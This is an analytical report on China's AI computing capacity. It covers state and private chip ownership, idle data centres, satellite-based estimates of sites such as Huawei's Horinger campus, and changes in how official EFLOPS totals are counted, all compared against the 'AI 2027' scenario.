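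The owner and the user are often different. DeepSeek, a private developer, has deployed its model on the data-centre cluster at Wuhu, while the city government of Qingyang uses DeepSeek's model on local machines. Some local governments have asked cloud companies to rent the chips in their idle centres. A city can therefore own chips that one private company manages and another firm uses, with the city subsidising the user's bill.

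The Chinese state could fairly easily direct the chips of its telecom companies and local governments, but it would also need those of private companies to reach the pooled 10% in the *AI 2027* scenario. State buyers relied more heavily on Chinese chips, while the large private firms still depended largely on Nvidia's in 2024. Taking over only the state's share would therefore leave out much of the equipment that is easiest to train models on.

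### State and private spending from 2026

Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) gives the largest figure for state spending. According to unnamed people familiar with the plan, agencies were drafting a five-year programme worth 2 trillion yuan, funded mostly by government bonds and state investment funds. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The draft was at an early stage and left out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Adding the power grid would bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

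Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had used the same number in January 2025, when they said new data infrastructure would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. That wording is looser, since investment that a programme "drives" can include private money. The matching totals suggest the two figures are linked, but Bloomberg's sources described a budget funded mainly by the state, which officials had not promised in the earlier announcement.

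On 31 July 2026, an NDRC spokesperson said that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, and that the sector relies mainly on investment by enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). If the 4 trillion covers all investment and Bloomberg's 2 trillion covers only the state-led part, the two figures are consistent and imply that half the investment is state-led. But "enterprises" includes the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, so the remark doesn't show that most of the money will be private.

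Individual companies' plans make an even split plausible. In February 2025 Alibaba announced it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or over $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure across three years. That averages about 127 billion yuan a year, nearly a third of the 400 billion a year in the draft state plan. Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and 31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to China Securities Journal (2026). Bloomberg has reported that ByteDance was considering capital spending of as much as $70 billion, almost a quarter of the state plan's five-year total.

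Adding these sums to the state's would count some money twice. When a city gives a start-up a voucher to rent Alibaba's chips, public money becomes Alibaba's revenue, which Alibaba may then spend on more chips. State-owned banks lend to private builders and have put their own data centres in the hubs. Analysts can identify owners fairly well but have no reliable way to trace the money to its original source.

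### The computing network in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, keeps EDWC but gives more weight to connecting and using the computing capacity China already has. It calls for several tiers of computing facilities and a nationwide network to join them (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, interprets this as a response to American export controls, since China needs to get more out of each chip if it can't buy enough advanced ones.

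In April 2026, China's leaders placed the computing network among six national infrastructure systems, alongside water, power and others. The layout now has eight hubs, ten national clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reported in October that new central guidelines on economic development also included the network.

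The network is partly a set of cables and partly a marketplace. *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's telecom authority, describes how the marketplace works. One national node issues each computing resource a unique identifier. Regional and industry nodes then list the available capacity, match it with customers and pass work along through standard interfaces. By September 2026 the national platform had over 10,000 business users and more than 200 providers, according to Xinhua. The official action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link the public capacity of the leading computing companies by 2026 and most public capacity nationwide by 2028. "Public" means offered to outside customers, so the plan does not cover chips that a company reserves for its own models.

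Connecting China's existing chips can increase how much computing they do, by an amount that depends on how much of the stock was idle beforehand. It doesn't raise China's share of the world's stock of chips.

### Idle centres in 2024 and 2025

Reports of unused computing centres began in early 2024. In the first half of that year, China's AI computing centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours (a card-hour is one chip for one hour), but customers used only 560 million, about a third. This is equivalent to roughly 390,000 chips on offer around the clock, with about 260,000 of them idle. By September, renting an Nvidia chip through the cloud cost less in China than in the United States, although export controls should have had the opposite effect.

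The surplus grew out of a shortage in 2023, when so many Chinese companies were developing large models that buyers paid one and a half to two times Nvidia's official prices. Local governments and firms from outside the industry also bought chips, assuming that owning them would be profitable. Many developers then gave up. Only about 10% of the 188 models approved by October 2024 were still in active training, according to an estimate that ChinaTalk treats with caution because its origin is unclear. Demand for running finished models was rising fast but hadn't yet made up for the drop in training.

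Utilisation varied widely by type of owner. The estimates that ChinaTalk translated put it at 40% to 60% for public cloud services, 25% to 40% for government clouds and no more than 5% for most privately held systems. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud cited public clouds' higher utilisation when lobbying the government for more business, so the gap may be exaggerated. But the low figure for government clouds fits the reports from the west.

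Three western data-centre clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, had filled only 34% to 41% of their racks, according to a May 2025 article by a Beijing telecom association that Hanso cites. The government's 2021 target was 60%. Servers in the filled racks can also sit idle. Irene and Nick describe a centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city that had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30% of the servers in them, so under 15% of its planned capacity was in use. The centre cost over 30 million yuan a year to run.

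Many data centres in western China ended up storing data instead of processing it, which led analysts to call the programme "Eastern Data, Western Storage". One cause was incompatible machines. Some centres had only ordinary processors and could not run work written for AI chips, and others used different operating systems or software. Huawei's chips needed extra programming before customers could move their models onto them. The problem continued after the surplus ended. A newspaper under the industry ministry reported in March 2026 that general-purpose machines still made up most of the capacity at some western hubs. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was still urging Chinese suppliers to make "usable" products easy to use.

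Poor connections were another cause. Leasing a private one-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some tasks the line made up 75% of the total bill. Routes could also be indirect, with data from Qingyang travelling west to Lanzhou before turning back east through Xi'an. Prices seem to have fallen since then. In June 2026 China Securities Journal reported that a leased line between regions that might once have cost over a million yuan a year now cost 200,000 to 300,000, although the two prices may be for different kinds of line.

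Even the large sites were often less capable than they sounded. In late 2024 An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, divided China's "10,000-card clusters" into fake, pseudo and true ones. A fake cluster has its chips spread across several data centres, where they can't work together. In a pseudo cluster the chips share a building, but the operator splits them among separate jobs. Only a true cluster can train a single model on all 10,000 chips, and even a true cluster is modest if its chips are as weak as Nvidia's H20.

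Beijing responded with the freeze on energy quotas and pilot schemes in six cities to put small, scattered centres to use through the cloud. Local governments also changed their contracts. Dezhou, in Shandong, required the builder of a 200 million yuan centre to operate it for at least five years and earn a minimum income from it. Zhongwei began rewarding builders only after they had found customers and installed the equipment, which removed the incentive to put up empty buildings. The new Five-Year Plan also warns against building infrastructure too far ahead of demand, though it is unclear whether officials will apply that warning to Inner Mongolia's 731 billion yuan plan.

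### From surplus to shortage

Cloud companies had expected the surplus to end around mid-2025, and by 2026 demand had clearly risen. Chinese AI services processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times the figure two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Most of this volume is inference, and in 2024 there had been too little inference work to fill the centres.

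Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough computing infrastructure and that limited supply was holding back its AI services. In 2025, Tencent had raised its capital spending by only 3%, less than it intended, because it couldn't buy enough chips. Its shortage coincided with the idle capacity in western China, which was no substitute for the chips Tencent wanted.

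Some shared capacity has also filled up. A manager at the server maker Sugon said in *织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper feature from July, that use of the national supercomputing network had risen from under 50% to full. The manager credited better scheduling between centres, including moving work away from busy periods. Sugon has an interest in the claim because it sells the machines and runs the network's core site at Zhengzhou. The figure also covers only one network, so it can't represent the whole country.

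The evidence points to a shortage of good, well-connected chips by the first half of 2026, so the 32% utilisation rate from early 2024 is out of date as a national figure. Some weaker centres still appeared to be underused. The March 2026 report on ordinary processors in western hubs also found that many eastern companies were reluctant to send their work there. In June, China Mobile was still gathering idle capacity from across Hubei to rent to AI start-ups, according to the Hunan Provincial Government website.

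### Dispersed zones and a single national site

Spreading data centres out has little effect on inference. Data takes about 20 milliseconds to travel between the eight hubs, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, and a person waiting for a chatbot would not notice. Training is affected much more, because its chips communicate constantly and links inside a building are thousands of times quicker. Better equipment can't remove the gap, because light needs about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Distant sites can therefore only train a model together if engineers find ways for them to communicate less often.

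China has large single sites inside its zones, including Huawei's at Horinger. China's first AI cluster with 100,000 Chinese-made chips was in use by the end of June 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). If those chips match Huawei's Ascend 910C, the cluster has 77,000 H100e, or about 40,000 at the lower conversion factor. The zone in *AI 2027* has 2 million H100e by February 2027, 26 to 50 times as much. In May 2026, all of Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute, about as much as one American campus, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis.

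Local plans mostly add dispersed capacity. Chongqing aims to have access to 100 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2027, some of it in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) supports clusters of 10,000 chips there as a "token factory", a site for running models cheaply. The national Five-Year Plan calls only for studying whether to build much larger clusters.

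A national site would also require control over private companies' chips, which the planned state network does not provide. Bloomberg found it unclear how the network would work with the private data centres of firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. To recreate the scenario's zone, Beijing would have to resolve this, then either move existing chips to one place or concentrate several years of new ones there. The companies that own the chips say they don't have enough.

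## What site surveys and satellite images show

Researchers can also measure China's AI compute from the outside, one site at a time. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using news reports, papers and public rankings. About 75% of the computing power they found was in the United States and 15% was in China. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, has since turned to satellite images, which show individual sites in much more detail but don't provide a national share.

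### How the 2025 survey built its list

Pilz and colleagues defined an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading system at the time. By March 2025 that meant at least 2,000 H100e. To find such systems, they ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for every 12-day period since January 2019, which returned more than 20,000 websites. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results, then checked the roughly 2,500 possible systems by hand.

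The researchers added systems from reports on how developers had trained well-known models, and from the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers submitted by their owners. Top500 entries often list the number of processor cores instead of chips, so they divided it by the number of cores per chip. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Pilz and colleagues cut the full list from 825 entries to 470. They removed 99 that fell outside their definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that were or might be spread over several sites, 15 that they did not think likely to exist as described, and 113 that were only planned. The planned systems would have held about 920,000 H100s, more than all the systems already running.

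These filters covered every country, but the single-site rule was especially hard to apply in China, where local governments often report one total for a whole computing zone. The researchers left out 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned because they couldn't tell whether the chips were in one place. At 0.15 H100e each, those chips would have added only 4,500 H100e. The researchers kept Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer with 108,000 processors that is about as fast as 6,000 H100s, although they were unsure whether its processors counted as AI chips.

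### The 15% share in two units

The shares of 75% and 15% are based on computing speed at 16-bit precision. In March 2025, the American systems on the list had a combined 910 EFLOPS, the Chinese systems 190 and those in the European Union 56.

Pilz and colleagues also converted the totals to H100e, which gave 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. In that unit China's share is only about 10% or 11%, depending on how much the remaining countries had. (The paper puts the American lead over China at almost nine times, but these figures give 7.7.)

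The shares differ because the conversion gives less weight to older and weaker chips. It takes each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to eight bits, and divides by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that runs no faster at eight bits than at sixteen therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. The conversion cut China's total by more than 40% and the American total by less than 10%, so most of the Chinese capacity on the list was probably counted with little or no speed gain at eight bits. Some of those chips may lack a fast 8-bit mode, and the owners of others may have published only a 16-bit speed. Either way, the survey behind the 15% figure also supports a share close to 10% when measured in H100 equivalents, the unit most later estimates use.

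China's share had also changed in earlier years, rising from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then falling to 15%. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the peak was real. Their list has so few systems that a single large one can noticeably change a country's share.

### Missing systems and secrecy

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They consider the split between countries reliable because their coverage of China falls in the same range. Their Chinese total was 10% of the 2023 figure from IDC, a market research firm, and 20% of its 2024 figure.

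That range allows for a large error in China's estimated share. If the survey found 20% of China's compute but only 10% of everyone else's, China's true share was about 8%. If it found 10% of China's and 20% of everyone else's, the true share was 26%. Measured in H100e, the shares in these two cases are about 6% and 19%.

Secrecy can make China's share look too large or too small. Before 2022, the United States responded to several Chinese supercomputer announcements with sanctions, including on the server maker Sugon, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips have an even stronger reason to keep them secret. The survey found none of the roughly 1 million H20s that Nvidia had reportedly made for China and less than 1.5% of the A800s and H800s. Missing such systems makes China's share look too small.

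American companies also hide much of their computing. The survey found fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google mostly uses internally and rarely gives locations for, and none of Apple's estimated 180,000 H100s. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the survey finds more of the computing in countries where public bodies build many of the centres. Official Chinese announcements also often omit the numerical precision of the speeds they quote, so the researchers could have recorded an 8-bit speed as a 16-bit one. All of this makes China's share look too large.

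The coverage checks suggest that the second group of errors was probably bigger by the end of 2024. The survey covered 20% of IDC's total for China, but only 9% to 16% of the world's chips, depending on whether the researchers compared it with chip production or with company holdings. The very low counts for China-only Nvidia chips seem to contradict this, but many Chinese entries give a speed without naming the chip, so they count towards the national total but not towards any chip type. This conclusion depends on IDC's figure being accurate.

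Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. The researchers withheld their method for finding these systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been censored or replaced with malware. The public version removes the names and links of Chinese systems and rounds their values to one significant figure, so a system with 14,000 chips is listed as having 10,000.

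### What replaced the survey

The 15% figure is for early 2025. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated, and the country ranking on its summary page, *AI Supercomputers*, dates from May 2025. Epoch now uses its customs-based measure to estimate national shares, and that measure gives China about 10%.

Epoch AI tracks individual sites in a database built from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. At launch, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late November 2026, it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling.

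Adding up this database by country would not update the 15% figure. Epoch generally includes sites that will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when finished, but it uses a lower threshold outside the United States to keep the list balanced, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The sites operating in March 2026 held 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e, or 26%, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch's analysis of how quickly the biggest sites are growing.

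### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the newer method to Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. They used high-resolution satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power the computers can draw.

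The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, so they need more cooling. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers and are therefore unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left that zone out. In the West and South zones, they found four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

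A finished building may still be empty, but satellite images of the site show signs of activity. One shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans have coloured ghost images around them. The satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each. Together with parked cars and the absence of construction work, these signs suggest that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

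Epoch then assumes that the buildings are as full as data centres across the surrounding Horinger New Area, where reported rack occupancy is about 76%. This reduces the figure for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, of which the three operating buildings account for 170. The occupancy rate includes other companies' data centres, so Huawei's own halls could be fuller or emptier. If they were full, the estimate for August would rise from 81,000 H100e to about 107,000. At 40%, close to the rate reported for some other western data-centre clusters, it would fall to about 43,000.

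No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye infer them from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after Huawei sells them. This gives a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs in the first building and only 910Cs in the others, or about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs altogether. They count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

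The 910Bs add 2,000 or 3,000 H100e. With unrounded inputs, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye check this result against Huawei's output. Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for Huawei's own flagship site.

If the 910C turns out to be no faster at eight bits than at sixteen, Horinger has only a little over 40,000 H100e.

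Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives the dates on which each building started up or should do so.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| Late December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

The December date is based on a local government notice that completion papers for the fourth building were filed around 23 September, plus three months for installing servers. For the fifth building, Epoch averaged the construction times of earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years from the start of the shell, and a similar one at Huawei's campus in Wuhu, which took about 550 days.

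The fifth building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch again applies the 76% occupancy rate and counts 76,000 chips, which add 37,000 H100e. That is about half an H100 per chip, less than the 910C by this measure. The last step of the projection therefore raises power by 63% but compute by only 36%. According to one report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch has not confirmed that plan and excludes it from the projection.

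### Horinger and Colossus 2

The world's largest AI data centre by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. In August 2026 it had 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page. That was about 14 times Horinger's compute. The Horinger estimate is uncertain, but Colossus 2 had eight times as much compute as even the top of the estimate's range.

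Colossus 2 had only 5.6 times as much power as Horinger. The rest of the gap comes from its chips, Nvidia B200s and B300s, which deliver about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. Cheap electricity in Inner Mongolia can offset at least part of the difference in running costs, but Huawei would need a site of more than 2,000 megawatts to match the compute Colossus 2 got from 946.

The gap has since widened. By late November Colossus 2 had reached 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times Horinger's August total, and no new building had begun operating at Horinger. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to have 1,824,000 in early 2027, nearly the 2 million in China's national zone at that date in the *AI 2027* scenario. If Colossus 2 then stopped growing, it would still have 13 times as much computing capacity as Horinger in February 2028.

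Horinger would have been among the world's largest AI computing sites in August 2024. The largest in Epoch AI's data was then Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. The largest site's capacity has since doubled about every seven months, so a site of that size was far behind two years later.

### The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou

China's first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips is the Sugon 8000, in the central city of Zhengzhou. In April 2026 Sugon announced that 60,000 chips were working at the site, mainly on scientific problems such as drug discovery (China Daily, *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, 2026). The company presented the full system at a Shanghai trade fair in July (China Daily, *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power*, 2026).

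A reporter from the state newspaper *Global Times* visited the hall in late August, which is better evidence than a trade-fair display that the machine exists and is running. Li Xuanmin (2026) writes in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* that it had been operating for more than a month by then. A visitor can't verify the chip count or the speed, though, and a state newspaper has little reason to question them.

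Sugon has published too little to give a firm H100e figure, but an earlier product allows a rough estimate. According to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*, the scaleX cluster has 10,240 chips and runs at just over 5 EFLOPS. That is about 0.49 PFLOPS per chip. If the Sugon 8000 uses the same chip, 100,000 chips would reach about 49 EFLOPS.

The estimate of the machine's compute depends on the numerical precision of its speed figure, which is missing. If the figure is for 16-bit operations and the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, the machine has about 49,000 H100e. If the figure is already for 8-bit operations, it has about 25,000. Both are well below the 76,000 it would have if its chips matched Huawei's 910C. Horinger has a similar number of chips but 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute.

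The hall covers only about 2,000 square metres. That is plausible for 100,000 chips, because Sugon cools its chips by immersing them in liquid and puts 640 in each cabinet, so they would need fewer than 160 cabinets. A building that small in the middle of a city would be easy to overlook in satellite images, even with the outdoor equipment needed to release its heat.

### Other large sites in China

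Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. The other is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and belongs to VNET, which builds and rents out data centres. Press reports mention several more, but the evidence that they are running is much weaker.

| Site | H100e | Chips | Evidence of operation |
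|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | about 123,000 | probably Ascend 910C | finished buildings in satellite images |
| Huawei, Horinger | about 81,000 | probably Ascend 910C and 910B | moving fans, water vapour, parked cars |
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | 25,000–49,000 | 100,000 Chinese-made chips | press visit |
| Z.ai, location not reported | unknown | Chinese-made | one unnamed source |
| Envision, Ulanqab | unknown | unknown | none beyond a finished building |
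| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | about 78,000 if built | at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | none, still planned |

The VNET estimate is the largest and among the least certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page lists four operating buildings with 221 megawatts of IT power since December 2025. Epoch assumed that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete. Epoch's latest image of the site is from May 2026. The user may be ByteDance, but Epoch marks this as speculative, and the chip type is also an estimate.

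The estimate of the site's computing power depends heavily on the assumption that it uses Huawei's 910C chips. If it does, it needed about 160,000 of them by the end of 2025, nearly a fifth of all those Huawei had sold by March 2026. With the chips used in Colossus 2, the same 221 megawatts would support about 260,000 H100e. Epoch expects the campus to reach 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts by late 2027, still using 910Cs, which would take about half a million chips.

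Official figures provide a rough check on Epoch's estimates for the two Inner Mongolian campuses. Epoch estimates that Horinger and the VNET campus together had about 164,000 H100e in May 2026, or 324 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. The official total for the whole region that month was 277 EFLOPS. If that total is for 8-bit precision, Epoch's estimates must be too high. If it is for 16-bit precision, the two campuses would account for 162 EFLOPS, nearly 60% of the region's AI compute. That is possible, but high for two sites in a region with so many data centres.

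Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has reportedly begun operating part of a 1-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* attributes this to Bloomberg, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. The same person said that Z.ai runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Ten thousand chips need only 15 megawatts at Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 1 gigawatt is probably what the site could eventually draw.

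The energy company Envision finished a building in Ulanqab in August 2026 and calls it the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). Epoch would start its three-month allowance for installing servers at completion, but completion does not show whether the owner has the chips to fill the building.

DeepSeek's project is at an earlier stage. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, as Epoch's Horinger projection implies, 160,000 of them would roughly match Horinger's current computing power.

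### From single sites to a national total

Horinger, the VNET campus and the Sugon 8000 together have about 230,000 to 250,000 H100e. Epoch's work on smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so these three sites hold at most an eighth of the country's AI compute, and less if the total has grown since. Most of the rest must be at sites that surveys have missed or left out as too small. Some could also be in warehouses or idle local centres.

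Comparing only the largest sites exaggerates the American lead. The five largest American data centres had about 4.85 million H100e in late November 2026, roughly 20 times the total for the three Chinese sites. Epoch's customs-based measure, which is meant to include every chip, puts US compute at only about seven times China's. American companies put much more of their compute into giant campuses, which are easy to see in satellite images.

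Site estimates are also not fully independent of national estimates. The power figure for Horinger comes from images, but the chip figure comes from Epoch's model of Huawei's sales. If that model had the wrong mix of chips, both Horinger's total and China's would be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right. The power figure is also uncertain, since Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

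Images reveal even less about who uses the chips and for what. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them, so Horinger's 81,000 H100e may not form a single cluster. A Chinese-owned campus can serve foreign customers, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which a survey of sites in China would miss.

Satellite evidence is strongest on whether China has secretly built an enormous computing site. The zone in *AI 2027* needs 2 gigawatts by February 2027, almost 12 times as much as Horinger's three operating buildings. It would take years of visible construction and several square kilometres of cooling equipment, generators and power lines. Cottier and Bye searched the main regions and found nothing close to that size. China could still have a large total amount of computing power spread over hundreds of smaller buildings,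 and a search for giant campuses would miss nearly all of it.

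## China's official computing figures

China's government publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, and no American agency publishes an equivalent. The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the numerical precision officials use. It should include the small, scattered sites that satellite surveys miss, but outsiders can't check it, and officials have changed how they count at least once.

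### Who compiles the total

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces a figure for China's intelligent computing power several times a year. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), publishes much of the detail. MIIT and the National Data Administration, which also gives a total, both put capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, as China Daily (2026) and Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported.

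More recent figures, for the end of June 2026, differ by about 10%. Xinhua reported 2,185 EFLOPS, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The gap is nearly three times the estimated compute at Huawei's Horinger campus.

In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a national census of computing facilities. Under a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, telecom operators, data-centre firms and cloud companies had to report their facilities in the city as of 31 March, whether built, under construction or planned. The form covered computing capacity, investment, the number of chips and the proportion made in China. A census of this kind counts chips by location, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

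### What "intelligent computing power" includes

Chinese statistics divide computing into general computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). A Huanqiu article defines intelligent computing power as capacity designed to train and run AI models. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) describes AI computing centres as built around AI-specific and accelerator chips.

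These definitions set no minimum speed, so an H20 or an old inference card counts, although Dean's threshold would exclude both. CAICT also calls the facilities "public" infrastructure, which makes it unclear whether the total should include chips that a company keeps for its own use. But its report covers data centres built by Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's cloud business, so CAICT probably intends to include at least those that serve customers.

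CAICT gives its totals at 16-bit precision, as does Xinhua for the 1,590 EFLOPS. The published totals aren't labeled as dense or sparse ratings, but one local example suggests they are dense. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a study of the computing economy, reports that Pinghu, a small city near Shanghai, has five clusters of the 10,000-chip class and 46 EFLOPS in operation. If each cluster has exactly 10,000 chips, that is 0.92 PFLOPS per chip, close to the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 0.99 PFLOPS. This is a rough check, since the clusters could have more chips, each less powerful.

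### A change of unit in early 2025

A 2023 government plan, translated by CSET, set a target of 300 EFLOPS of total computing by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%. China seemed to be on course at the end of 2024. MIIT counted 280 EFLOPS in total, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to China Daily. Three months later, CAICT put intelligent computing alone at 748 EFLOPS.

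| Date | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Published by | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | none, probably 32-bit |
| March 2025 | 748 | CAICT | 16-bit |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT and CAICT | 16-bit |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and National Data Administration | 16-bit |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | none |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | Xinhua; National Institute of Data Development | 16-bit; none |

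China's reported computing capacity rose eightfold in one winter, probably because the older official series used 32-bit speeds. Actual capacity did not grow that much, since IDC had already estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024. Nvidia rates its A100 at 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and 312 trillion at 16 bits, so switching from 32-bit to 16-bit ratings can by itself multiply a chip's contribution by 16.

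Figures for the eight computing hubs show the same break. In early 2025 the hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing power, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent computing. China Daily (2025) reported that in August the head of the National Data Administration gave 620 EFLOPS for the hubs and 780 for the country. CAICT's report on AI computing centres gives the older hub figure just after the new national one, without noting any difference in unit. Dividing the 174 EFLOPS by the new national figure would suggest that the hubs had 22% of China's intelligent computing power, but the August figures put their share at about 80%.

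### Whether capacity doubled in six months

In August 2025, MIIT announced at a conference that the total for June was 788 EFLOPS, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). By December the total had doubled. It rose by 802 EFLOPS, or 134 a month, compared with 13 a month in the previous quarter and about 99 a month in the first half of 2026. Both totals use 16-bit speeds, so another change of unit can't explain the jump.

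The half-year increase of 802 EFLOPS would also have required an implausible number of new chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C runs at 0.75 to 0.8 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the increase would need about a million of them, two and a half times Huawei's reported production target for all of 2025. Smuggling added to the supply, but Epoch AI's median estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is smaller than this increase.

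Weaker chips would have to be installed in even larger numbers. IDC's figures imply that China added 309 EFLOPS in 2024, when buyers took more than 2.7 million accelerator cards. That averages 0.11 PFLOPS per card, slightly less than an H20 provides. At that average, the increase reported for the second half of 2025 would have required seven million cards.

Better counting probably accounts for part of the rise, since registering existing machines raises the official total without adding any chips. CAICT's study of the computing economy, published in September 2025, acknowledges that government statistics had lagged behind new capacity and that the baseline was unclear. It describes a national platform on which data centres register their computing power, storage and racks.

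The number of data-centre racks in use also rose 27% in six months, from 10.85 million in June to 13.73 million in December, after rising 4% in the previous quarter. CAICT estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by only about 15% a year over the previous five years. China may have built unusually fast in late 2025, but widening the count would produce the same pattern.

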